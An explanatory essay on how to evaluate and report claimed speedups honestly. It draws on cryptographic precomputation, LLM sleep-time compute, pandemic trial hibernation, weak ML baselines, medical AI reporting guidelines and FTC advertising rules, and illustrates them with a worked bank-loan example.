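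Cryptographers rate an encryption system by how many steps an attacker needs to break it. P-256 is an elliptic curve, a mathematical structure that many internet services use to generate their keys. The best published attack on it took about 2^128 steps, far more than any computer could perform. *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete* (Bernstein and Lange, 2013) showed that, under the standard definitions, there was an attack that needed only about 2^85 steps, roughly nine trillion times fewer.

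The attack depends on a table prepared in advance. To build it, the attacker takes many long, random-looking walks from point to point along the curve, each from a start whose secret number the attacker has chosen, and stores the end points. To break someone's key, the attacker starts a new walk from that key. If it meets one of the earlier walks, both follow the same route from there to the same stored end point, and the attacker can work out the key's secret number.

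In slides about the work, Bernstein and Lange estimated that the preparation would take about 2^170 steps, four trillion times as many as the ordinary attack needs in total. They expected nobody would ever do it and said people using P-256 had no reason to worry. But the standard definitions counted only the work of running an attack, not preparing it, so by those definitions the system was far weaker than cryptographers had assumed.

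Cryptographers had already tried to close a similar loophole. If we count only the steps a program performs, a program containing a gigantic table of every possible answer can break P-256 in 258 steps. An influential definition from 2000 therefore added the program's length to its running time. This accounts for storing the table, but not for computing its entries. Similarly, a company would understate the cost of a database if it counted the server but not the staff who filled it.

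Bernstein and Lange recommended two changes. The first was to multiply running time by chip area, which raises the total for an attack that stores a huge table. By that measure, preparation gave the attack on P-256 no real advantage. The second was to consider whether anyone could construct the attack.

Sharing the preparation among many keys does not make the attack faster than one without a table, because an attacker without a table can also reuse work from one key to the next. Spread over four trillion keys, the preparation would come to about 2^128 steps per key, the same as the ordinary attack on a single key. But Bernstein and Lange cite earlier research in which attacking many keys together divided the steps per key by the square root of the number of keys. Attacking four trillion keys this way would take 2^149 steps in total, about two million times fewer than the preparation alone.

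In other cases, reusing work done in advance does save time. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack on an old, weak form of Diffie-Hellman, a method by which two computers agree on a secret key. Many servers used the same large prime number, and one week of preparation was enough to attack all connections that relied on it. The preparation took about 89,000 core-hours (hours of work by one processor core). Attacking each connection then took about 70 seconds on a 36-core server, or 0.7 core-hours.

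The full work is about 89,000 core-hours for a single connection, 9.6 core-hours each for 10,000 connections, and 0.8 each for a million. Reporting only the 70 seconds would give a good idea of the work for a million connections but a very poor one for a single connection.

### Language models that work before the question

A person who uploads a long document to an AI system may not ask about it for several minutes. In *Sleep-time Compute*, Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) had language models use such gaps to write notes on the context, such as a document or a body of code, with conclusions that might be useful later. When the question arrives, the model answers from the notes with less reasoning.

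To test this, Lin and colleagues split mathematics problems into a context and a question. In one context, two players take turns removing one or four pieces from a pile, and whoever takes the last piece wins. The model can look for the winning pattern before it receives the question of how many pile sizes favour the second player.

With the notes, models needed about a fifth as many tokens (the fragments of text that a model produces) after the question arrived to reach the same accuracy. The gain was small for OpenAI's o1. On the easier set of problems, models that could reason at length after the question did slightly better without the notes, perhaps because the notes contained distracting material.

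The fivefold saving doesn't include the tokens used to write the notes. Lin and colleagues counted those separately and found that the average cost per question fell by a factor of up to 2.5 when ten questions shared one context. The total cost was less favourable when few questions shared a context.

Even the 2.5 is a saving in cost, not in work. It assumes that a token costs ten times as much after the question as before it, because providers have to pay more for fast answers. Invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose an answer takes 1,000 tokens without notes and 200 with them, and the notes take 20,000 tokens, shared among ten questions:

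| | Without notes | With notes |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens after the question | 1,000 | 200 |
| Share of the notes | 0 | 2,000 |
| Total tokens per question | 1,000 | 2,200 |
| Cost, if later tokens cost ten times as much | 10,000 | 4,000 |

The cost falls by a factor of 2.5 while computing more than doubles. A company paying the bill may care only about the cost, but anyone estimating electricity use needs the number of tokens. With these numbers, the notes would save computing only if more than 25 questions shared them.

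Notes written in advance also have to be relevant to the later question. Lin and colleagues used another language model to score how predictable each question was from its context, and the notes helped more when the question was easier to predict. In a trial on software projects, the notes cut the number of tokens used later by a factor of up to about 1.5. The researchers scored whether the agent changed the right files, not whether the new code worked.

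*IdleSpec* (2026) tested the method on agents that wait for tools such as web searches, where the next step depends on a result that hasn't arrived yet. On one set of tasks, a small model used 3,393 tokens on notes during the waits, but its token use outside the waits fell only from 7,126 to 7,048. Accuracy dropped from 26.4% to 21.3%, though scores varied by several points between runs. A stronger model's average accuracy across the tests barely changed.

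The researchers who ran these tests have a competing method, in which the agent drafts plans for both a useful and a useless result. On the same tasks, this method raised accuracy to 31.8% and cut the tokens the agent generated when it wasn't waiting by 16%. Total tokens rose by 58%, partly because the agent had prepared for outcomes that did not occur.

### Training as preparation

Training a model is also work done in advance, and some preparation is hard to distinguish from training. In *Do Language Models Need Sleep?*, Lee, McLeish and colleagues (2026) describe a method in which the model makes extra passes over recent text and stores the result in some of its weights, the numbers that determine its output. More passes improved the model's performance without slowing later answers. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) suggests scheduling this work while the system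 waits for a tool or a user.

Ordinary training usually serves far more decisions than one set of notes does. If training a general model takes 10 million processor-hours and people use it for 10 billion decisions, each decision's share is 3.6 seconds of processor time. Leaving that out hardly changes the result. But suppose a bank's staff spend 4,000 hours labelling old loan files to train the bank's own model, and the bank then uses it for 2,000 loans. Each loan's share is 2 hours of staff time, a large part of the 5 hours the analyst used to spend. If the bank has to retrain the model when interest rates change, the retraining counts as upkeep.

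Processor-hours and staff hours need separate totals, because adding them would treat an hour of a computer's time like an hour of a person's. A comparison that counts the time spent training the software but not the analyst's years of education would be biased against the software. If the training and the education each serve thousands of cases, it is reasonable to leave out both and say so.

### Approvals given in advance

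An influenza pandemic can be over before a clinical trial is ready to start. In 2009, one trial of steroids for critically ill patients began two to three weeks after the peak and recruited 26 of the 438 patients it needed. For a later trial, researchers in Nottingham obtained the approvals before any pandemic and then put the trial into "hibernation". *Conducting a randomised trial during an influenza pandemic* (Brittain, Meakin and colleagues, 2015) reports that the trial had approvals at 40 sites, and that the team checked each site every year and aimed to recruit the first patient within four weeks of activation.

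*Improving readiness for recruitment through simulated trial activation* (Lim, Meakin and colleagues, 2017) describes a drill at one hospital, 14 months after its approvals were in place. The trial medicine arrived on day 28, and a doctor posing as a patient joined on day 30, as arranged. The drill turned up outdated documents and wrong contact details. A quality check on the medicine was also late because the person qualified to do it was away and had no cover. The exercise cost £1,995, which belongs under upkeep along with the annual checks.

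It is fair to start the clock at activation when the question is how soon patients can join a trial, since the approvals are already in place. A claim about how much work it takes to set up a trial would have to include the work of getting those approvals, as well as the work on trials that hibernate until they are obsolete.

Approving a rule in advance is different from approving a case. Suppose the credit manager at the baker's bank signs a rule that accepts every loan below a certain amount if the customer's score is high enough. Approving a loan that fits the rule then takes no time, but the manager has never looked at the bakery. A person or system still has to check that the rule covers the case, and the time this takes should be counted as part of the decision. If the bakery's score is based on last year's accounts and the business has since lost its biggest customer, the rule may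 approve a loan that the manager would have refused.

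## What an honest evaluation of a speedup must report

A reader needs to know nine things before trusting a speedup, and each omission makes a different error possible. The nine are what preparation was involved, where the clock starts and stops, how long the whole process takes, which cases the figure covers, how long the slowest cases take, what the baseline was, who did the work, how good the decisions were, and whether the gain lasted.

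### Timing every case from start to finish

Before collecting any data, an evaluator should choose the events that start and stop the clock, and use the same events with and without the tool. Otherwise, someone who has seen the results can pick the starting point that makes the tool look best. For a loan like the baker's, the clock would start when the bank receives the application and stop when the money arrives or the bank turns the applicant down.

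An evaluation should report the end-to-end time as its main result and list the stage times beneath it. Readers who see only the stage times can miss that a bank's customer waited as long as before, but they need those times to understand why. If analysis shrinks by four hours while human review grows by three, the bank needs both figures to see that most of the time saved in analysis is now spent on review.

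The evaluation should count every case that entered the pipeline, including those sent to a person and those the applicant abandoned. Suppose 80 out of 100 applicants used to get a loan, after a median of 5 days. With a new tool, the bank asks for more documents at the start, 20 more people give up, and the remaining 60 get their money after a median of 4 days. The median is a day shorter, but only 36 of the 100 applicants might have their money by day 5, compared with 40 before. Reporting the share of all applicants who are paid within 5, 10 and 30 days avoids this error, because an abandoned application never counts as paid.

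Those shares also show the slow cases, which a median can hide. Half the customers could wait twice as long as before without changing the median. An evaluator who prefers to report times can add the time by which 90% of cases were finished.

### The best available baseline

An evaluation should compare a tool with the best process the organisation could run without it, which may be better than the process the organisation used before. If a phone call on Monday would have brought in the baker's tax return a day earlier, software that also saves a day is no faster than the phone call.

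*Twelve Ways to Fool the Masses When Giving Performance Results* (Bailey, 1991) gives mock advice to researchers whose new parallel computers struggled to match ordinary supercomputers. One suggestion is to time the new machine when nobody else is using it and the old one during a busy period. Another is to run both many times, then publish the new machine's best time and the old one's worst. A third, for researchers with only a small version of a machine, is to calculate how fast a full-sized one would be and leave out that they never ran it.

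McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, measured how common weak baselines were in research that uses machine learning to solve partial differential equations faster. Scientists use these equations to describe how things such as air and water move, and computers can take a long time to solve them. They found 76 articles that claimed to beat a standard method on equations related to fluids, and judged that 60 of them (79%) had used a weak baseline. Another two were doubtful, and 14 seemed fair.

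They applied two rules. The first was to compare methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. A standard method can also give a rougher answer in less time, so comparing its most precise setting with a rough answer from machine learning is unfair. They point out that without this rule, one could conclude that a method is orders of magnitude faster than itself. The second rule was to choose a standard method that is efficient for the problem.

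McGreivy and Hakim then reproduced ten of the results with stronger baselines, and the standard method performed better in seven. One speedup fell from a thousandfold to sevenfold, and another became a tenfold slowdown. Articles with fair comparisons tended to report smaller speedups, so a very large one is a reason to check the baseline more closely.

The 79% figure applies only to this field and depends on the two researchers' judgement of each baseline. The ten reproduced results were mostly from highly cited articles on relatively simple problems, so they are not a random sample. But both rules also make sense for decisions. A loan officer who is allowed to skip half of the checks will be faster even without AI, so a fair test has to hold decision quality constant.

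Even fair comparisons give a distorted picture if researchers publish only the favourable ones. Of the 76 articles that claimed a win, 80% mentioned speed or cost relative to standard methods in the abstract. McGreivy and Hakim also sampled 60 articles on a technique whose users know it is slower than standard methods for such problems. Only 8% of those mentioned relative speed in the abstract, and 12% mentioned it anywhere. A bank that tries five tools and publishes the best one's result should also publish the other four.

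### Labour, errors and lasting gains

The labour count should cover everyone whose work the process needs, whoever employs them. The SEC's cases over Nate and Presto both concerned workers investors had not been told about. If a vendor's staff correct the software's output overnight, a bank that counts only its own employees will mistake outsourcing for automation. The count should also include each case's share of the preparation and upkeep. Otherwise, an organisation could appear to save labour when it has only done the same work earlier.

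To measure quality, independent reviewers can check a random sample of decisions without knowing which ones involved AI. They should count both false positives and false negatives, because a lender that approved everyone would be very fast and would never wrongly refuse a loan, but would also approve loans it should have refused.

Finally, the evaluator should measure again once the tool is no longer new. Early results can be too pessimistic, as with the AI scribe users whose after-hours work rose before it fell, or too optimistic, because a vendor may send its best engineers for the launch and staff may check the output more carefully while they still distrust it. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, an October 2026 review, includes a trial by Sibley and colleagues in community mental health. Treatment delivery became more efficient, but patients attended fewer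 appointments, and staff gradually followed the intended procedure less closely. Reporting the first and sixth months separately would show whether a gain is growing or shrinking.

### What medical guidelines ask for

Medicine has the most developed rules for reporting tests of AI. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) presents CONSORT-AI, which adds 14 items to the general checklist for randomised trials. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) presents DECIDE-AI, a checklist for small, early studies in which the AI already affects the care of real patients. The table compares both checklists with the nine requirements.

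| Information | CONSORT-AI with the general checklist | DECIDE-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clock start and stop | Yes, if time is an outcome | Partly, as part of defining outcomes |
| End-to-end time | No | No, only changes to the workflow |
| All cases | Yes, including exclusions and unusable data | Partly, including how often staff used the tool |
| Slow cases | No | No |
| Best baseline | A description, but no test of its strength | Comparison group optional |
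| Hours of labour | No, only the expertise users need | No, only who the users are |
| Hours of preparation and upkeep | No, only how each site installed the tool | No, only users' training and data processing |
| Errors | Yes, or a reason for not analysing them | Yes |
| Results over time | Only the dates of follow-up | Users' learning curves and changes to the tool |

A trial could therefore follow either checklist in full and report only that radiologists read each scan 20 seconds faster. This is understandable, because the checklists are mainly meant to help readers judge whether a tool is safe and benefits patients. Vasey and colleagues proposed two items on health economics but dropped them after the experts they consulted rated them lower and called them a separate aspect of evaluation. They made the comparison group optional because early studies are usually too small to show that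 a tool works better than standard care. That is reasonable for a first safety test, but a speedup cannot be measured without a comparison.

Newer guidelines have filled few of these gaps. The *CONSORT 2025 statement* updated the general checklist, adding seven items and a section on open science. In *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists*, Vinay, Jodalli and colleagues (2026) found 27 guidelines for AI in healthcare published between 2020 and 2025. These include STARD-AI for diagnostic accuracy, TRIPOD-LLM for language models and CHEERS-AI for economic evaluations, where labour would normally appear as a cost. *ESR Essentials*, a set of European recommendations on AI in medical imaging, comes closer to measuring the whole pipeline by listing waiting times for treatment among the main outcomes for trials.

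Researchers also don't always follow the guidelines that exist. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* reviewed 65 trials and found that the median trial reported 90% of what the CONSORT-AI guideline requires, but many omitted the software version. Only 3 of the 52 journals that published the trials endorsed or required the guideline. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) examined 74 reports and found larger gaps. Only 23% gave full information about the version, and only 36% did so about errors. Ko and colleagues gave credit only when a report met every part of an item, so some of the difference comes from stricter marking.

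Wenderott, Krups and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of artificial intelligence implementation on efficiency in medical imaging*, reviewed 48 studies of AI in routine use. Of the 33 that measured time, 22 reported that tasks became faster, but 17 did not explain how they obtained the times. Three pooled analyses of comparable studies found no significant effect, though the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a sizeable gain or loss. More than half of the 48 studies had an actual or potential conflict of interest.

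### Evidence for advertising claims

Companies that advertise in the United States are legally required to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it, under a policy that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) set out in 1984. What counts as reasonable depends on several factors, including how much harm a false claim would cause and how much the evidence costs to produce. A company that says "tests prove" something must have such tests.

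The FTC applied this principle to AI in a 2025 case against Workado, which had advertised its software as 98% accurate at detecting AI-written text. According to the FTC, the software had been trained to classify academic writing, and independent testing found it only 53% accurate on general text. A speed figure based on a bank's easiest loans could similarly mislead customers.

However, the FTC's policy does not list what an advertiser must measure. A vendor with good evidence for "90% faster analysis" could probably advertise it without finding out when borrowers get their money. Whether the advertisement was deceptive would depend on what customers took it to mean.

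### Why studies often measure one stage

Researchers also have a statistical reason to measure a single stage. End-to-end times vary so much from case to case that a small improvement is hard to detect. For two groups of equal size, the number of cases each group needs is approximately:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / d²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the times, and d is the difference between the groups on the same scale. Logarithms are useful because a few cases usually take far longer than the rest. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which is the chance of detecting a real difference of size d.

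Suppose σ is 1.2, so about two-thirds of cases take between 0.3 and 3.3 times the median. For a 5% cut in time, d is 0.051, the logarithm of 0.95 without its minus sign. The formula gives about 8,600 cases per group. The baker's bank, which completes four loans a day, would need 17 years to collect enough cases for both groups.

Real processes do vary this much. In one study from the review by Wenderott and colleagues, the mean wait for emergency patients' brain scans with bleeding was 85 minutes, with a standard deviation of 194. If the times followed a log-normal distribution, a common model for such waits, σ would be about 1.35. Radiologists' reading times vary much less. In another study from the review, they took a mean of 7 minutes 1 second per CT scan without AI, with a standard deviation of 2 minutes 55 seconds. Under the same assumption, σ would be about 0.4.

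| Cut in time | Cases per group, end-to-end time (σ = 1.2) | Cases per group, one stage (σ = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8,600 | 950 |
| 10% | 2,000 | 230 |
| 20% | 450 | 50 |

A tool also has a larger percentage effect on its own stage than on the whole process. In the CT study, reading time fell by 22%, a drop that could be detected with only about 40 scans per group. A researcher with a small budget is therefore more likely to find a clear effect by measuring reading time than by measuring the whole process, which may show no effect even with thousands of scans.

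Detecting very small gains requires impractically large trials. The confidence interval for time to diagnosis in LungIMPACT, the trial of chest X-ray prioritisation, implies a σ of about 1.0. At that σ, detecting a 13-hour gain in 46 days would have required more than 110,000 patients with lung cancer in each group.

But a smaller study can still disprove a large claim. With 450 cases per group, a bank could not confirm that payouts came 5% sooner, but it could easily show that they did not come in half the time. Reporting the confidence interval as well as whether the result was significant lets readers see which claims the data rule out. The bank can also adjust for factors known to affect the time, such as whether the applicant is self-employed. If these explain half of the variance in the logarithms of the times, the study needs half as many cases. Randomising by day or week means it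 needs more, because cases in the same queue tend to be slow or fast together.

### A minimum set of measurements

A small organisation may not have the resources to measure all of this, but it can still learn a lot from five timestamps per case, a labour count and an error rate.

| Timestamp | Baker's loan | Time since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| The case arrives | Mon 9:00 | |
| The information is complete | Wed 9:00 | 48 h |
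| The analysis is ready | Wed 14:00 | 5 h |
| Someone with authority decides | Fri 10:00 | 44 h |
| The action is complete | Fri 13:00 | 3 h |

Most organisations already store several of these times, though often in different systems.

To measure labour, the bank can add up the hours everyone worked on loans in a month, including contractors and the vendor's staff, and divide by the number of loans completed. To estimate the error rate, independent reviewers could check 200 randomly chosen decisions, which would take 100 hours at half an hour each. If they found 10 errors, the estimated rate would be 5%, with a confidence interval from roughly 2% to 9%. A sample this size could reveal a serious problem but not a small change in quality. The bank would still need a comparison group to attribute any change to the tool.

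Secrecy is a stronger objection. A military that published how long it takes to strike a moving target would tell its enemies how soon they need to move. It could instead publish the ratio between the times with and without AI, or let an auditor with security clearance check the measurements. Outsiders would have to trust the auditor, but they would know that someone independent had seen the data. A company can also keep its times confidential, but then it should not advertise a speedup that nobody outside can check.

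Vendors may also object that they update their software every few weeks, so any careful evaluation will be out of date by the time it appears. Frequent updates are a good reason to record the software version, as Liu and colleagues recommend, and to collect timestamps continuously instead of in one large study. Vasey and colleagues accept that a tool may change during an early evaluation, as long as researchers report when and why it changed and what happened to the results.

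Stage times also remain useful after an update because they put an upper limit on the time later versions of the analysis tool could save if the rest of the process stays the same.

### An advertisement rewritten

Suppose the maker of the bank's analysis tool advertises it with the sentence "Our AI makes business lending 90% faster." An honest report of the evidence, with invented results, might read:

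> We tested version 4.2 for six months in 40 bank branches, starting three months after installation. Each week, a computer chose at random which branches used it. All branches had the same online form and phoned customers about missing documents. The software cut the median time for analysing an application from 5 hours to 30 minutes. Borrowers received their money after a median of 96 hours with the software and 100 hours without it. This difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval: 13% shorter to 6% longer). Nine in ten borrowers had their money within 19 days in both groups, and 7% of applicants in each group withdrew. Each loan took 4 hours of work instead of 8, including checks by our own staff. Set-up and maintenance added 0.6 hours per loan. Independent reviewers found errors in 4% of decisions with the software and 5% without it, a difference too small to show that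 either was more accurate.

Few people would read all that in an advertisement, so the company could publish it online and print a shorter version: "Cuts the work on a business loan from 8 hours to less than 5. Your customers will get their money about as soon as they do now."
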